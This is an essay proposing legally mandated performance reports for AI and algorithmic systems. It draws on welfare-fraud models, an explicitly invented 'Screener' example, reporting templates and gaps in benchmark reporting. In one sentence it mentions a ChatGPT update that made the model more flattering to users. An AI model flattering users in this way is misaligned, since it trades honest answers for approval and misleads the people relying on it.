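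If a platform sets an error target in advance, successful appeals can show that it missed the target. Suppose it declares that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, or 4.7%. It has missed its target however few people appealed, because errors that nobody appealed can only add to the total. The exception is if more than 36% of the reversals had some other cause, such as goodwill or new evidence. The check can't show that a platform met its target, since few reversals may just mean that few people complained. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, haven't yet tried the check on real data.

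Amsterdam's experience shows why the report must include rates in use. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The model's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, written before the pilot had ended, listed the results of a bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained when the city used the model on real applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped it. The entry may have described the earlier tests accurately, but applicants couldn't learn from it how the system would treat them.

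Triggers for reporting have to be specific. The DWP retrains its model after "a significant reduction in performance" but gives no number, so nobody outside the department can tell whether such a reduction has happened. Retraining is also not enough, because an organisation could retrain a failing model several times without telling anyone that it had failed.

### An invented report

Suppose a company advertises a program called Screener as "95% accurate" at detecting benefit fraud, and a benefits agency uses it to choose claims for review. This example and all its figures are invented.

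| Item | Advertisement | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended purpose | "Detects benefit fraud" | Selects new housing benefit claims for a caseworker to review; not for stopping payments |
| Version and settings | None | Screener 4.2, in use since 10 November 2025 |
| Metric, unit of analysis and threshold | "95% accurate" | One claim is one trial. At a threshold of 0.70: accuracy 95%, sensitivity 60%, PPV 22%. The agency uses 0.60 |
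| Test data and exclusions | None | 20,000 claims from three cities, 2022 to 2023, 400 of them fraudulent. The company left out 2,500 claims with unfinished investigations |
| Uncertainty | None | 95% intervals: sensitivity 55% to 65%, PPV 20% to 25% |
| Subgroups | None | Born abroad: 15% of claims flagged, PPV 6% (156 of 2,600 reviewed). Others: 6% flagged, PPV 14% (1,284 of 9,400) |
| Comparator and target | None | Old checklist, on another 20,000 claims chosen at random: 1,400 flagged, PPV 10%. Target set in December 2025: PPV of at least 15% |
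| Rates in use | None | January to June 2026: 200,000 claims screened, 14,000 flagged, 12,000 of those reviewed, 1,440 judged fraudulent (12%). Caseworkers also reviewed 2,000 random unflagged claims and judged 20 fraudulent |
| Changes | None | The agency lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 on 1 January 2026 |
| Signatory | None | The company's technical director for the test; the agency's head of operations for the rates in use |
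| Access | None | The regulator may rerun the test and draw case files at random. Both parties keep records for six years |
| Triggers | None | A report every six months, and within 30 days of a new version, a new threshold or a month with a PPV below 10% |

The headline is true. In the company's test, Screener was right about 19,000 of the 20,000 claims. But a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 19,600.

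The headline accuracy figure would also barely reflect the decline in Screener's performance in use. Caseworkers judged 1% of the sampled unflagged claims fraudulent, which suggests that Screener missed about 1,860 frauds among the 186,000 unflagged claims (95% interval about 1,200 to 2,900). If the flagged claims still awaiting review resemble the others, Screener caught about 1,680 frauds. Its sensitivity in use is then about 47% (range 37% to 58%), and its accuracy is 93%. Accuracy has dropped by only two points since the test, while the share of flagged claimants who are honest has risen from 78% to 88%.

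With only the advertisement, a regulator could ask little more than "95% of what?" The full report allows much better questions:

- Why did sensitivity fall after the agency lowered the threshold? On the same claims, a lower threshold can never reduce sensitivity, so the agency's claims probably differ from those in the test.
- Why does Screener flag claimants born abroad about two and a half times as often as others, when it is right about them less than half as often?
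- How would the test results change if the company added the 2,500 unfinished investigations?
- Did caseworkers know which claims Screener had flagged? If so, they may have been readier to find fraud in those claims. The DWP withholds this information from its employees for a similar reason.
- Why did the agency keep using Screener after missing its target, and is finding 12 frauds per 100 reviews instead of 10 worth the price?

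A regulator may accept the answers. The agency may have had good reason to expect an update within weeks, but it would have to give that reason, which nobody could have demanded based on the advertisement.

### Existing templates

Researchers have already designed reporting templates that cover parts of this list. The most established, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), sets out 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report. For general-purpose models, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of what a developer has tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a working website that gathers published benchmark results and shows which details are missing.

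| Item | TRIPOD+AI | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended purpose | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Version and settings | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Metric, unit of analysis and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Test data and exclusions | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subgroups | Yes | No | Partly |
| Comparator and target | Partly | No | Partly |
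| Rates in use | No | No | No |
| Changes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Signatory | No | Partly | Partly |
| Access | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Triggers | No | Partly | No |

TRIPOD+AI, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards don't call for rates in use. That isn't a flaw in TRIPOD+AI, which is for reporting a finished study, but a regulator couldn't simply adopt it. TRIPOD+AI is strongest on patients, exclusions and subgroups. EvalCards has no field for a confidence interval, but it calls for developers to explain how outsiders can challenge a claim, who will respond and how soon. Evaluation Cards records who ran a test and with which settings, but it sets no pass mark and makes no field mandatory.

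The survey by Reuel and colleagues shows how much developers and testers leave out. It covers 101,955 results for 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had published results. The outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none.

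Some of that gap may come from how the website collects results. It copies many from leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a paper. Even so, without the settings, a reader can't tell which of two conflicting scores to believe. Where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than five points in about half the cases. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 76.4 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro in one source and 12.0 in another.

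Dhar and colleagues ran into similar problems when they filled in cards for three models. The developer of Qwen3-4B-Base said it had trained the model on 119 languages, but the researchers could find tests in only 63. The developers of OLMo 2 had averaged six safety tests into a single score, which didn't show which risks the model handled badly. The researchers call their format preliminary and haven't yet tested it with users.

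A good template doesn't ensure complete reporting. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies using machine learning reported only 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. Many of those studies probably predate the checklist, so their researchers couldn't have followed it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60%, but only 4 of 28 studies reported on updating the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of research on joint replacement, cites a check of abstracts that found fewer than one in five reported performance with a confidence interval.

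Companies selling to governments have left out even more. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a form with 23 questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and found that 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number. One vendor that did give a number wrote only "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Vendors described the intended use of their products much better, perhaps because that description also helps sell them.

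A mandate to publish can produce many more documents without ensuring that they contain the important facts. Britain's register of algorithms was nearly empty for more than two years, until the government instructed its departments in 2024 to publish entries. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counts 125 entries, all but nine of them from 2025 or later. But the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withheld 17 fields from the entry for its fraud model, including those on data collection and sharing.

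Governments and researchers have tried checklists, vendor forms, public registers and a website that flags missing details. A single legal duty covering all twelve items, with targets fixed in advance and signed rates from real use, is still a proposal.

### Dividing the duty

As with DERM, neither the provider nor the deployer holds all the data. If a law made the company behind Screener report everything, the company would have to guess at the agency's error rates, and if it made the agency report everything, the agency would have to copy claims from the company's brochure.

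Each party should therefore sign for what it controls:

- The provider reports the claim, intended purpose, version, test data and test results, with their uncertainty and subgroups.
- The deployer reports its threshold and other settings, the amount of use, the errors found, results for its own subgroups, and how its previous procedure performed.
- Each reports its own changes to the other within a fixed time, because either can make the other's figures out of date.

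The AI Act already divides some duties in a similar way, but it doesn't require deployers to count errors and exposure for a regular report. If fifty agencies used Screener, someone would also have to combine their results. The provider is the obvious choice, as long as it publishes the worst, best and average results, and the regulator can see each agency's figures. A company that runs its own system, as Waymo does with its taxis, can report nearly everything itself.

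Many products contain another company's model, which complicates this division. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about training data because the developers of the underlying models hadn't shared that information. These vendors can't be expected to know whether the test cases were in the training data, but they should still report an error rate, because a vendor can always test its finished product on new cases. The underlying model's developer should have to tell vendors whenever it changes the model, so that they know when to test again.

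### Models without a single purpose

The developer of a general-purpose model can report on every ability it advertises, even though it can't report one sensitivity or name one comparator for the whole model. If it announces a coding score, for example, it would have to publish the model version, tools, effort setting and number of attempts, and disclose whether it picked the score from several runs. It would also have to list what it hasn't tested. Dhar and colleagues similarly point out that a claim to support a language doesn't establish that anyone tested the model in it.

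A reporting duty would also need to cover the benchmarks themselves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks to show legal compliance should disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and when someone last substantially updated the test. The questions could stay secret. These disclosures would help a regulator spot a benchmark that is no longer a useful test, but nobody has yet tried making them a legal requirement.

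Rates in real use are harder to report because a developer can count conversations but usually doesn't know whether an answer was right or what the user did with it. It could ask experts to grade a random sample of conversations from a few common or risky uses, such as medical questions, and report how many conversations of each kind there were. A company that uses the model to build a product with a definite purpose, such as a chatbot for benefit claimants, would file an ordinary report for that purpose.

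The rules for when a new report is due would have to cover changes that leave a product's name the same. When OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, most users had no reason to think they were talking to a different model.

### Objections to a mandatory report

A long report would be expensive for small companies, mainly because of the need to review unflagged cases. Most other items cost little, since a company should know its product's version, threshold and exclusions before selling it. At an hour per claim, the invented agency's 2,000 extra reviews would take one employee more than a year. That is manageable for an agency with 200,000 claims, but a town with 2,000 claims would have to review all of them to get a sample of similar size. Towns could pool their samples or accept wider intervals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only where there are enough cases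 for a check to be informative, and publishing how much of the system has no target. The number of people affected is a better basis for exemptions than company size, since a firm with ten employees can sell software that screens millions of people.

Vendors also worry about trade secrets. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain anything it sent to a government. Another didn't want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge". But most of the twelve items concern results, and a competitor can't rebuild a model from its PPV. Where a report needs technical details, the vendor could give them to the regulator in confidence.

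The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, because people who know what raises their score can change their answers. This justifies withholding the list of inputs. The DWP withheld the model's version number and how often it uses the model, for which this reason is much weaker. Figures for subgroups are harder to judge, because they could show a fraudster which kind of claimant to impersonate. Someone other than the reporting body should decide what can be withheld. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British charity, told Trendall that people can challenge a public body that refuses a freedom of information request, but have no such route when it withholds part of a register entry.

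Privacy conflicts with measuring subgroups. The DWP asks claimants optional equality questions and uses the answers for this kind of analysis only if at least 70% respond. Too few flagged claimants answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic it could examine. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A statistics office could survey a random sample of claimants, keep their answers away from caseworkers and publish no figures for very small groups. People who feared an investigation might still not answer, so some uncertainty would remain.

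Publishing more numbers can also create false precision. The DWP reports that the model was 49.24 times as likely to flag claimants aged 66 or over as those aged 35 to 44. The older group made up 0.1% of the data, and the department advises caution, but it publishes neither the counts nor an interval. The two decimal places make the estimate look more certain than it is. A duty to publish counts and intervals would fix this, but intervals can't correct an unreliable way of deciding which claims are fraudulent. In both the DWP's figures and the invented report, a claim counts as fraudulent because an employee decided that it was. The report should therefore also state how often a second employee, working independently, reached the same decision.

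Fixed metrics encourage gaming, as Goodhart's law predicts. The invented agency could raise Screener's PPV by flagging only the most obvious cases, but the same report would show a drop in sensitivity. Definitions and targets are easier to exploit. Agarwal and colleagues expect some companies to set targets too lax to miss, or to redefine which cases a target covers. They would require companies to publish the targets they use internally and explain any revision. An inspector would need access to internal documents to confirm that the published targets match the internal ones. When a definition changes, the company should recalculate its earlier figures under the new one, so that readers can distinguish real improvement from relabelling.

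The most awkward objection is that firms will measure less if their measurements can be used against them. Some organisations don't measure even without that threat. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. These admissions don't show that fear of liability was the reason, but they suggest that waiting for organisations to measure voluntarily won't work.

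A law can give companies a reason to measure performance and report it truthfully by treating a missing measurement as a violation and punishing a false report more severely than a bad result. It could also waive the fine for a missed target if the company reports the problem promptly and corrects it by a deadline. People harmed by the system would keep their right to compensation. The waiver would have to end if the company knowingly let the harm continue, because otherwise it could keep running a harmful system without being fined by reporting the problem every six months.
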